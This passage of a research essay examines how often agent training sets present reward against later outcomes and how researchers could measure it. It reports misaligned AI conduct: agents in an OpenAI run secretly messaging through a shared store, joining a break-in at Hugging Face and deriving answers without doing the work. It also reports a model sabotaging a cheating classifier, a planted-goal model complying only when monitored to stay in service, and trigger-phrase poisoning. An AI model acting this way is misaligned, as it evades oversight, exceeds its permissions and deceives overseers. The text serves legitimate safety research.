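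On tasks like this, a model that cared about the user would lose far more reward by asking a question than by anything else, including writing maintainable code. Training on such tasks could teach a model to guess in cases where a real user would rather answer a question.

The "length" cells would probably involve no loss of reward in most attempts. On a test set that Du and colleagues used to follow one training run, the share of attempts that used up their token budget by repeating themselves rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percent. Most of the other attempts presumably had enough tokens left for a test or a few notes.

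### What public tasks can't tell us about private ones

How much reward an agent gives up by caring about later outcomes depends in large part on how a company uses the tasks in public datasets. One company might set a generous token limit for a repair task, while another might deduct reward for every token used on the same task. A company could also have a second model score the quality of the code. Reworking the code might then receive more reward than patching it, which would remove the conflict between reward and quality. If the company kept the repository from one task to the next, the agent's work could affect later tasks, as a later section discusses.

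Companies may also train on different tasks. Public repository tasks draw heavily on open-source projects, where somebody has already described the problem and solved it. Brown recommends building new training tasks from records of what deployed agents do, and companies with many users have large private collections of these records. Real requests are often vague, so tasks built from them could contain many more decisions like the one about the missing dates. Whether those decisions became conflicts would depend on whether the training setup let the agent ask questions and rewarded good ones.

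## Agent environments: what builders report and what agents have done

Agents that use websites, spreadsheets and company software have more ways to affect the future than a coding agent in a sealed container. They can book rooms, change customers' records and send messages, and in a real office these actions would still matter the next day. In training, they matter later only if some of their effects last after the run ends. Builders have described how some of these training environments work, and investigators have examined a few cases in which agents left things behind for one another.

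### What developers buy

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in 2026 at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. An environment, as they describe it, consists of the actions a model can take and the software that those actions affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Math and coding tasks came first, but demand is now growing quickly for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They give these examples:

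| Environment | Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository | Fix a bug | Whether the tests pass |
| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates | The final answer |
| A copy of a Bloomberg terminal | Find five-year growth rates for a list of companies | Whether the figures match the correct ones |
| A copy of Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | How the output compares with a reference solution |

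These graders check only what the agent has produced by the time it stops. Most of the tasks also involve little conflict between the reward and later outcomes. For example, the cheapest listing earns the reward and is also the right one for a traveler who might book it. Conflicts are more likely when the work has to stay correct after the agent stops. A pivot table can show the right totals when it is graded and still leave out rows that someone adds later.

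SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts more than 35 companies that sell environments, and one group of them specializes in cloning websites. Real sites don't always allow agents. Amazon, for example, blocks most of them. A clone avoids this problem. It also has no real users, so a fake review on a cloned shopping site misleads nobody.

Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, so builders have a strong reason to restore its data between runs. If one agent booked the cheapest listing and the booking stayed in the system, the next agent would find a different listing and the grader would mark its answer wrong. This is an inference from how the graders work, because Barber and Denain don't report what builders reset or how long a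 typical run lasts.

Several interviewees wanted models to succeed on a task at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and a developer might drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Near the lower limit, training often can't penalize an agent for neglecting its task. By the earlier formula for mixed groups, at a 2 percent success rate, a group of eight attempts has only a 15 percent chance of producing any update, and a group of 64 has a chance of about 73 percent.

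### Long tasks without conflicts

Interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks, such as those where an agent must visit several websites before submitting anything. Longer tasks contain more tradeoffs between earlier and later results. But if the reward comes at the end and the training update credits it to every action, those tradeoffs all fall within the episode.

Garg (2026), who runs the environment builder Theta Software, writes in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* that a "sixteen-hour" task often means one that would take a person sixteen hours, however long the agent runs. Changing the colors throughout a large workbook could take a person days, while an agent might do it with a short script. Garg cares more about whether early decisions affect later ones. An agent that misreads a log at the start of an investigation may search in the wrong place for hours.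 That makes the task harder, but it doesn't set present reward against later outcomes, because the agent also loses its reward.

In an invented example, an agent runs a simulated shop for 365 days, and its reward is the shop's final bank balance. A better refrigerator costs $2,000 and adds $10 a day to profits. If the agent buys it with 335 days left, the refrigerator earns $3,350, a net gain of $1,350. The shop has less money for months, but training rewards the purchase because it raises the final balance. An agent can therefore learn to be patient within the year without caring about anything that happens after it.

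With 65 days left, the refrigerator earns only $650, and buying it lowers the final balance by $1,350. An agent that cared about the shop's long-term future might buy it anyway. If the developers delete the shop after day 365, the choice isn't a conflict under the formal definition, because the refrigerator can't improve any later outcomes. An agent that expected the shop to stay open would still lose reward by buying it. If the next run started with the same shop and equipment, the choice would be a conflict with a sacrifice of $1,350.

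The refrigerator pays for itself only if the agent buys it with at least 200 days left in the simulation. In a long simulation, the most useful decisions for finding conflicts between reward and later outcomes are therefore those whose drawbacks come before the end and whose benefits come mostly after it. An agent's many sensible investments in the first months don't show whether it cares what happens after the simulation ends.

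A grader can also wait for later consequences and count them in the episode's reward. In one of Garg's examples, an agent repairs a failed software deployment, and the grader may need to read the system's logs after the new version goes live. A repair that looks right but fails on release then loses reward. Consequences that appear after grading, such as a failure a week later, still don't affect the reward.

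### What can survive a run

*From Pixels to Digital Agents*, by Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 2,000 papers about training environments. It defines a task partly by ρ₀, the probability distribution over the states in which an agent can start. In these terms, an environment resets cleanly if the next run's starting state follows the same distribution whatever the agent did in this one:

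P(next starting state | a) = ρ₀ for every action a

An environment contains a channel if some action changes the next run's starting state. An agent can also affect things outside the environment, such as a live website.

Luo and colleagues classify environments along seven dimensions, including the number of agents, the form of the reward and how much of the situation an agent can see. None of the seven covers what persists after a run, so their classification doesn't show how common channels are.

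They also distinguish tasks that end from tasks that continue indefinitely. Continuing tasks could easily produce conflicts. For example, an agent might look after a server for months, with a training update every hour that counts only that hour's reward. Skipping maintenance would raise the reward now but cause trouble later. Developers can avoid this by adding an estimate of future reward to each hour's total, which extends the episode in Carlsmith's sense.

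The table lists the main things an agent might leave behind and whether developers normally wipe them.

| What the agent leaves | Wiped before the next run? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Files in its own container | Normally yes | Published coding setups, and OpenAI's use of a separate container for each run |
| Records in a copied website or app | Probably yes | Inference: graders need the same data each time |
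| Messages to helpers on the same task | Unknown, but they mainly serve the current task | Inference from OpenAI's description of its collaboration tool |
| Files in a store that many runs share | Not always | OpenAI's package store kept them for weeks |
| Changes to a live website | No | The developers usually don't control the site |
| Entries in a lasting memory | Unknown | The builders' accounts above don't cover this |
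| The record of a successful run | Often no | Barber and Denain report that developers reuse these records |

A lasting memory creates a conflict between reward and later outcomes only if the memory lasts longer than the period the reward covers. In the Minesweeper training described earlier, the reward covered every attempt that the model could look back on, so its memory created no such conflict.

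Developers sometimes train models to imitate records of successful runs, so what an agent writes during such a run could influence a later model. Because the agent usually has to succeed before developers will reuse its record, a model that wanted to influence its successors this way would have a reason to earn the reward rather than give it up.

### Notes in a shared store

OpenAI intended agents to work in isolation in most of its training and evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent worked in its own container, but many containers got their software from the same internal package store, which created an unplanned channel between agents.

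In May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes, and over time the store became a message board. The message board lasted until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the store after a security problem and erased the messages in the process. By July 8, agents in an evaluation had found a new way to leave messages there.

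The request for the file doesn't suggest that the agent cared about later episodes. It took little effort and might have helped the agent finish its own task. OpenAI found that agents often wrote notes to shared systems to store information for themselves or to see how the systems worked. Other agents found these traces and sometimes inferred that they could collaborate. Information can therefore pass from one run to another even when the agent that wrote it didn't intend it to.

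OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents could use an official tool to divide up a task. It says improvised communication was rare during training, but that training reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These measurements are the closest available evidence of how often agents in real training use such a channel. But they can't serve as a conflict rate, because they don't separate messages that lowered the sender's reward from messages that raised it.

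### Training can reward readers more than writers

Training would reinforce asking for help because an agent that gets an answer may go on to earn the reward. Giving help is different, and a small invented example shows how the training update affects it.

Suppose eight agents attempt the same task and can all read a shared store. Four would succeed on their own, so the average reward is 0.5 and each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5. Now one of the four posts its answer, and an agent that would have failed reads it and succeeds. Five attempts now score 1, and the average rises to 0.625:

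| Attempt | Advantage without the post | Advantage with the post |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the answer | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reads the answer | −0.5 | 0.375 |

Posting took almost no effort, but it lowered the helper's advantage because the reader's success raised the group average. The reader gained far more than the helper lost. If the reader had been working on another task, its success would have counted toward a different average, and the helper's advantage would have stayed at 0.5.

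Under this kind of update, training mildly discourages helping others with the same task, strongly encourages using help, and neither encourages nor discourages help with other tasks that doesn't set the helper back. But the same model both gives and receives help. An agent that learns to look for a message board will probably also learn how to write on it, and one that answers a question may get something useful in return. So training could reinforce a general habit of sharing even if it never rewards help that brings nothing in return.

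This is one possible explanation for what OpenAI saw, and nobody has tested it. But it shows why the amount of traffic between runs is a poor measure of conflict. Almost all the posts on a busy message board might come from agents trying to raise their own scores.

### Agents that risked their own scores

The July evaluation produced much better evidence that agents will sometimes act for the benefit of other runs. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and many of the tasks were probably impossible. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what happened (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part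 in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Most of the agents seem to have joined the break-in for the sake of their tasks. The investigators had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. The labeling agents marked 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

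Agents were more generous on the message board. By an automated count, they sent about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 that asked questions or made requests. Many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. The agent that started the board later gave its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent had less use for the findings, so it probably lost little by sharing them.

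Other agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn how the grader worked. An agent could no longer act once it had submitted its answer, so some set up ways to send information back afterward, even though a mistake could make them fail. Others tried experiments that were likely to make them fail. One agent that expected to be gone before the results arrived called its contribution altruistic. This fits the definition of acting for a later outcome about as well as anything researchers have observed.

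The agents also considered what they could lose. Those organizing the experiments looked for volunteers that were near the end of their budgets or believed they had already lost their scores. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated before agreeing. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. Another agent, which had first proposed sending information back from the grader, prepared an ambitious version of the test but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10 percent, and perhaps more than 20.

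AI agents picked out these individual cases from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. Wijk and colleagues say these reviewing agents made errors and may have described the behavior too charitably. If the cases are representative, they suggest that the model gives weight to other agents' success but sacrifices that success when its own score is at stake. In the earlier formula, R + wV, w would be above zero but too small for wV to outweigh much reward.

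### What the volunteers actually gave up

The volunteers were wrong about their scores. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without doing the work. They didn't trust this shortcut because they believed the grader would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's grader didn't check for this, and according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have received a perfect score just by submitting the answer.

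An agent that had the answer but deliberately spoiled its run to help the others therefore estimated its sacrifice at close to 0. Under the formal definition, which uses the actual grader, the sacrifice was close to 1, a full score.

Since this was an evaluation, the scores didn't lead to any updates. In training with the same grader, the outcome would have depended on what other agents did. If seven of eight agents had submitted the answer and the eighth had wrecked its run, training would have penalized the eighth as heavily as the earlier agent that left notes. If the grader had been as strict as the agents believed and the task had been impossible, the volunteer would have faced no penalty.

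Agents may therefore be most willing to help other runs in the situations where training discourages it least. An agent with an impossible task has time for other things and loses nothing by doing them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 percent), but those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Builders try to keep impossible tasks out of training, but the May notes began with tasks that had become impossible by accident.

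The incident is also a poor guide to frequency because the investigators chose transcripts from agents that had found the board, and some of those agents ran for days with budgets far beyond what ordinary users get. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If we take that to mean 20,000 or more, the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6 percent of the total. We don't know how many of the others would have risked their scores if they had found it. Agents were also more likely to take part when they had a larger budget for reasoning, so the same model could produce different rates in shorter runs.

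It is also unclear how much of the generosity came from a goal. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, and other agents on the board gave them assignments that they may have treated as instructions. One agent justified a costly experiment by saying it should obey the collective. A model that follows instructions from anyone who sounds official could behave this way without having a goal for the outcome of any run, including its own.

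### A classifier for other runs

In 2025, Anthropic reported a case involving a single agent, with no message board that could have influenced it. The model had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. In a separate evaluation, researchers asked it to help build a classifier to detect this kind of cheating, and it sometimes deliberately weakened the classifier. The classifier would not have been applied to the model's work in that episode, so weakening it could only have helped the model, or other models, cheat later.

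The model may have valued reward in other episodes and been protecting a way to get it. Or it may have mistakenly expected the classifier to judge its current work, in which case it was pursuing reward in the current episode. Training on cheating might also have made it more inclined to sabotage in general, without giving it a particular later outcome to aim for. All three explanations are consistent with the model weakening the classifier, but they predict different behavior in other situations.

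We also can't tell from this case whether the model would have given up reward to weaken the classifier. Suppose a training task asked for the same classifier and set the reward to the share of cheating it caught in a test. If the model could build one that caught 90 percent but submitted one that caught 60 percent, it would lose 0.3 in reward, and training would discourage the sabotage. If the grader checked only that the program ran, both versions would earn full reward. Developers could use the two graders on otherwise identical tasks and see whether the model still weakened the classifier when doing so lowered its score.

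## How the frequency could be measured

Researchers could look for conflicts between reward and later outcomes by reading training tasks, by following what happens after the tasks end, or by running a model deliberately trained to optimize for later outcomes. All three designs work best with a developer's private data, but a smaller version could use public collections such as the Olmo 3 prompts or the SWE-rebench V2 repository tasks.

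### Reading a sample of tasks

An audit could run as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random from each regime. Pretraining text can stay out, because its design already rules conflicts out.
2. Give an auditor each task together with its grader, its time and token limits, and a list of what survives the run.
3. For each of the four later outcomes (the user's welfare, the lasting quality of the work, reward for other copies, and the model's own influence), the auditor either marks "no conflict" or writes down two actions. One is better for reward and the other for the later outcome. The auditor also estimates the reward at stake and notes whether the conflict is real or depends on a false belief that the work will survive.
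4. Have another auditor repeat this independently, and have a language model mark the same tasks.
5. Report the results separately for each regime and each later outcome, along with how often the auditors agreed.

The percentage of tasks on which two auditors agree would be misleading. If each marked a random 1 percent of tasks, they would agree on 98 percent, almost all of them tasks that neither had marked. A better measure is the number of tasks both auditors marked divided by the number that at least one marked, which would be about 0.5 percent for the random pair.

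Reading is slow. If a repository task takes half an hour to understand, two auditors need 3,000 hours for 3,000 tasks, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A language model could read far more, but its raw count can be badly wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction. Let f be the true share of tasks with a conflict, p the share that the model marks, q₁ the chance that it marks a real conflict, and q₀ the chance that it leaves a conflict-free task unmarked. Then:

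f = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ from tasks that people have also labeled. When the model does little better than chance, the denominator is small and the corrected estimate is imprecise. The estimate's variance grows with one over the square of the denominator, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

When conflicts are rare, even an accurate model can give an unreliable estimate of their frequency. Suppose that 0.1 percent of tasks contain a conflict, and that the model catches 90 percent of those and wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest. It marks 1.09 percent of all tasks, and 11 out of 12 marks are false alarms. If researchers corrected for false alarms using a rate of 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, their estimate of how often conflicts occur would fall below zero. To measure the false alarm rate with a standard error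 of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 10,000 conflict-free tasks.

The model is more useful for deciding what people should read. Out of 100,000 tasks, it would mark about 1,090, and auditors who read all of those would find 90 real conflicts. They would then read 3,000 of the unmarked tasks to check for misses. Only ten conflicts would remain among nearly 99,000 unmarked tasks, so the auditors would probably find none. That result would imply that the model missed at most about 100. The estimated rate would then be between 0.09 and 0.19 percent. Without the model, auditors who read 3,000 random tasks would find about three conflicts, for a range of 0.02 to 0.29 percent.

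### When the sample contains no conflicts

If a share f of tasks contains a conflict, the chance of seeing none in n random tasks is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for f gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley. If an audit of 3,000 random tasks found no conflict, the upper bound would be 0.1 percent, which still allows 10,000 conflicts in 10 million episodes.

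The 10,000 is an upper bound and would be a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound in further calculations as a precaution may give worse answers. They recommend starting from what is already known about the rate. Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't produce a single estimate, because there are several ways to express that assumption. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely before the audit, the expected number of conflicts afterward is about 3,300. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, gives about 1,700.

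In practice the bound would be higher than 0.1 percent. If auditors notice only 60 percent of conflicts, it rises to 0.17 percent. If they split the 3,000 tasks evenly among four types of training, the bound for each type is 0.4 percent.

An audit is also less informative when its tasks are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Training tasks have the same problem, since hundreds of them may share one copied website and one reset procedure. If 3,000 tasks came from 30 environments, and every task in an environment either had a conflict or didn't, the audit would amount to 30 observations, and the upper bound would be about 10 percent. Auditors should therefore sample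 many environments and read a few tasks from each.

### Running tasks past their end

An auditor has to guess how an action would turn out, but researchers could measure it by saving a copy of the environment at a decision, such as whether to patch some code or rework it, and trying both choices. The agent would finish the task many times from each choice, and the researchers would average the rewards. They would then keep the environment running to see the later outcomes, for example by giving the finished code to another agent for a series of later tasks or by simulating a year of use. The share of decisions where the choice with the higher average reward has the worse later outcome would estimate the conflict rate.

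One way to measure the frequency is to try different actions from the same saved point and score each on both present reward and later results. Nobody seems to have done all of this, but Liang and colleagues did part of it for shopping advice, as did Patel, Pan and their colleagues for finished code.

Such comparisons need many runs. In the invented repair task above, a patch passes 90 percent of the time and a rework 84 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 490 runs of each. If each run took the full 50 minutes allowed in Du and colleagues' example task, testing one decision would take about 800 hours of computing, not counting the later tasks.

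With too few runs, noise would produce false conflicts. If two actions are equally good in both present reward and later outcomes, chance decides both rankings, and they disagree half the time. A dataset full of harmless ties could therefore seem to have a conflict rate of 50 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that would help here. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A similar test for conflicts would run one action twice under two labels and count how often the two rankings disagree.

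The measured frequency also depends on which actions researchers compare. Comparing too few can suggest a conflict where there is none under the formal definition. For example, a patch might earn more reward than a rework but leave worse code, while a third repair is best on both counts. Researchers can also miss a real conflict if they try only actions that the model often takes and leave out the one that is best for later work.

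Keeping an environment running also changes it, because the developers of most published coding setups delete the container after a run. Later tasks in a preserved container would therefore measure what would have followed if somebody had used a repair. That is the right measurement for a model that believes its work will survive. To find real channels between runs, researchers should leave the developers' reset in place and check whether the agent's actions change how the next run starts.

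Finally, researchers have to decide how long to track outcomes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, analyzes an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps. In the worst case, the decisive rewards come just after the steps the agent considers, and its loss grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). Researchers who follow a repair for a month would similarly miss trouble that starts in the second month.

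### An earlier count of how often foresight matters

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) is a precedent for making similar measurements across many environments, though it predates the current training of language-model agents. It covers 155 small environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 grid worlds. Nothing in them happens by chance, and the longest lasted 200 steps. The researchers listed every state and the result of every action, in some cases for tens of millions of states, so they could calculate the best action exactly.

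They then tested how well an agent would do with almost no planning. The agent scores each available action by the total reward it would get from taking that action and then playing at random until the end, averaged over all the ways the random play could go. Always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds. The reinforcement learning method PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 but in only 15 of the other 51.

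Where this wasn't enough, an agent could try every sequence of k actions before switching to random play. The effective horizon combines the depth of that search with the number of random playouts it needs:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

A is the number of actions available at each step, and m_k is the number of playouts per sequence needed to find an optimal policy at least half the time. H is at most 10.2 in the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*. Trying every sequence of 50 moves might take 10²⁵ steps, while PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

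The effective horizon, H, doesn't measure how far into the future an action matters. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which every good action earns an immediate reward. If all those rewards come at the end of the episode instead, H stays about the same, because random playouts still reach the end and collect them. But the effective planning window, an older measure of how many steps of reward an agent must consider to choose well, grows from one step to the whole episode.

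The planning window is the closer model for counting conflicts, because it depends on whether leaving out later rewards changes the best action. In an environment small enough to list completely, researchers could calculate the best action in each state for reward up to the end of the episode, then recalculate it with the next episode's reward included. The share of states in which the two actions differ would be an exact conflict rate for one later outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues' two-thirds figure is not such a rate, because they counted only rewards inside the episode.

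The approach is hard to extend to real training because nobody can list every state of a code repository. The team's results also apply only to environments without chance events. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) covers environments that have them. However, a language-model agent can choose any command it could write, while the games allowed at most 18 actions per step.

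### Planting a preference and looking for lost reward

Researchers could train a model to prefer a known later outcome and see where this lowers its reward, rather than search tasks for conflicts. This model and a control model, given the same amount of training without the preference, would attempt the same ordinary tasks with learning switched off. Any shortfall in the first model's reward would be due to the preference. The shortfall would reflect real conflicts, including ones that no auditor thought of, but also cases where the model diverted effort from the task or gave up reward by mistake.

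Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, did something similar for a different purpose. They used invented documents and further training examples to give an open model the goal of helping all users as much as possible over time. They then put it in settings where a company policy limited how much it could help, such as a sales job that required it to push a more expensive plan. Reward went to following the policy. These are the shares of monitored episodes in which each model followed the policy before any reinforcement learning:

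| Setting | Model with the planted goal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the more expensive plan | 9.9% | 47.3% |
| Sending certain questions to a weaker model | 19.4% | 95.8% |
| Skipping code checks for users who don't pay | 1.0% | 2.1% |

In the first two settings, the planted goal greatly reduced the model's reward, so the method can detect a conflict. The coding setting also had a conflict, but both models nearly always did the more helpful thing and lost the reward. A comparison with a control measures only the loss that the planted preference adds, so it misses any loss from a concern that both models already had.

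These gaps are not evidence about ordinary tasks, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues designed the settings around the conflict and worded the requests to bring out the motive they wanted to study. Their control also had much less training than the other model, so some of the difference may come from the amount of training rather than the goal. The model's help benefited its current users immediately, so part of the lost reward reflects concern for them rather than for anything after the episode.

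Learning should be off during the comparison, as the next stage of the experiment shows. The team trained the model for 20 steps of 128 attempts each, monitoring every attempt and rewarding the model for following the policy. In the sales setting, it learned to follow the policy nearly every time when monitored, but it still mostly recommended the cheaper plan when it wasn't. Its reasoning often described compliance as a way to stay in service and help more people later. Comparing rewards at that point would have shown almost no loss, although the model still had the goal. Models that understand their training might refuse to give up reward from the start, as a later section discusses.

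A null result means little unless researchers know that the model acquired the planted preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checked its method by training three models to please different targets (the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership) and testing whether the method could identify each model's target. A similar check would work here. Researchers could include some tasks where acting on the planted preference is known to sacrifice reward, and confirm that the model gave up reward on those.

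The cost is moderate. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues spent about $48,200, including repeats on other models. Measuring very small losses would cost far more.

### Frequency, sacrifice and choice

The average reward that a model loses to conflicts in each episode is the product of three quantities:

mean loss = share of episodes with a conflict × sacrifice × chance of the costly choice

The following numbers are all invented. Suppose conflicts occur in 0.1 percent of episodes, favoring the later outcome in a conflict means giving up 0.5 in present reward, and the model does so in 20 percent of conflicts. Suppose it also diverts effort to later outcomes in 5 percent of episodes, giving up 0.01 in reward each time.

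| Source of loss | Calculation | Mean loss per episode | Total over 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit trades | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Diverted effort | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5,000 |

Diverted effort reduces reward five times as much as explicit trades here, but an audit for explicit trades would miss all of it. If conflicts were ten times as frequent but only 1 percent of them led to a choice that gave up reward, explicit trades would reduce reward by 0.00005 per episode, half as much as before.

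The kind of loss matters as well as its size. Penalties for diverted effort may only teach a model to be brief. As a result, 2,000 penalties of 0.5 for explicit trades might change its goals more than 500,000 penalties of 0.01 for using too many tokens. Researchers should report the three quantities separately, along with their product.

A model's chance of giving up reward is hard to measure when it is low. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a behavior, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many prompts. This could help predict whether a model that never gives up reward in a small test will do so in a long training run. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways to train a model to produce realistic examples of its own rare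 behaviors, which researchers need to study what such choices look like. No earlier training method beat sampling until some real examples turn up and then fine-tuning the model on those. Examples from the fine-tuned model can't be used to count how often the original gives up reward, because the fine-tuning is meant to make that choice common.

Looking for the mean loss on ordinary tasks would be hopeless with these numbers. Suppose tasks are scored 0 or 1, vary evenly from impossible to certain, and are equally hard for both models apart from the small loss. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, which in this case cuts the variance of the difference from 1/2 to 1/3. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of d, each model then needs this many episodes:

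n = (1/3) × (2.8 / d)²

For the explicit trades, d is 0.0001 and n is about 261 million, many times the length of the training run. For diverted effort, n is about 10 million. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller, but each repeated answer requires another episode.

Combining the designs solves much of this problem. If auditors first pick out the tasks with conflicts, the mean loss on those tasks is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and each model needs only about 261 episodes. The audit measures how often conflicts occur, and the planted preference shows how much reward a model with that preference gives up. If the comparison finds no difference, researchers still need to report how large a loss they could have missed and, ideally, compare it with a threshold set beforehand.

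### How many examples change a disposition?

Even a precise mean loss would not show whether training on the conflicts changes what the model cares about. One result suggests that a few examples could be enough to do so. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on pretraining text that included some harmful documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

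The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. When the team fine-tuned an already trained chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of bad examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

If 250 conflicts were also enough to remove a goal, an audit of 3,000 tasks would be far too small. In a run of 10 million episodes, 250 conflicts are 0.0025 percent, so the audit would have a 93 percent chance of finding none. Lowering the upper bound to 0.0025 percent would require finding no conflicts in about 120,000 sampled tasks.

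But there are good reasons to doubt that the number carries over. The poisoned documents taught a new response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so no other training text taught a different response. A goal can affect behavior in many situations, and ordinary training may keep reinforcing it wherever it leads to high reward. The documents also contained the exact text the model was meant to produce. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model that made the penalized choice 20 percent of the time, with one attempt at each task, would get only about 50 penalties from 250 conflicts. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data and whether the effect would survive later training. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

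Sometimes the share of bad examples in the data matters, rather than their number. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. They found that the damage roughly follows a power law in the corrupted share of the data, so a fixed number of bad documents does less harm in a larger dataset. Nobody knows whether removing a goal is more like this kind of general change or like learning a response to a trigger, which depends on the number of bad examples.

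The surrounding data can also determine whether examples have any effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request came from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Their explanation is that without the ordinary lists, nothing in the data linked German to the name rather than to the task of writing numbers.

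This is a problem for an audit, which looks at tasks one at a time. It also suggests that training on conflicts could go wrong if they all came from one simulated shop. The ordinary tasks around them might teach the model that reward takes priority over later outcomes in that shop, and leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged.

Researchers could measure the number directly by extending the planted-preference design. They would give several copies of a model the same preference, then train each on the same ordinary tasks mixed with a different number of conflicts between reward and later outcomes, such as 0, 25, 250 and 2,500. Repeating this with ten times as many ordinary tasks would show whether the number of conflicts or their share of the training set matters. The final test should use different kinds of conflicts from those in training, both with and without signs of monitoring, because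 a model that has only learned when to take the reward would pass a test that resembled its training.

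## Why future training may contain more of these conflicts, or fewer

Any count of conflicts between reward and later outcomes would soon go out of date, because developers keep changing how they train models. Changes that let one episode affect another would add conflicts, while changes that bring later outcomes into the reward, or stop the model from affecting those outcomes, would reduce them. Nobody has measured these effects, so the evidence consists of arguments about how each training method works and forecasts of which methods developers will use.

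### Copies that work together

Two AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that conflicts will become more common. They wrote that training on automatically checked tasks currently seems to lack interaction between episodes, but they don't expect that to last. They focused on models that pursue reward. Such a model might pursue it only for the current episode, or for every copy that shares its parameters, and both goals lead to the same behavior when episodes can't affect one another.

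Some researchers suspect that when a model starts to pursue reward, it may treat other copies' reward as its own from the outset, because people usually write about an AI system as a single thing with one name and developers train models to keep the same character in every conversation.

Copies of a model often work on the same software project, so developers have a reason to train them on shared projects. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program, and each part works half the time. If all ten received the average score, one agent's success would raise the reward by 0.1, while luck in the other nine parts would typically move it by about 0.15. Scoring each agent on its own part removes that noise, and the two researchers expect developers to score agents this way.

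Separate scores also penalize agents for helping each other. In this example, an agent that stops to explain its code might lower its own chance of success by 0.1 and raise another agent's by 0.5. The average score would rise by 0.04, so there is no conflict under a shared reward, but under separate rewards the helper loses 0.1.

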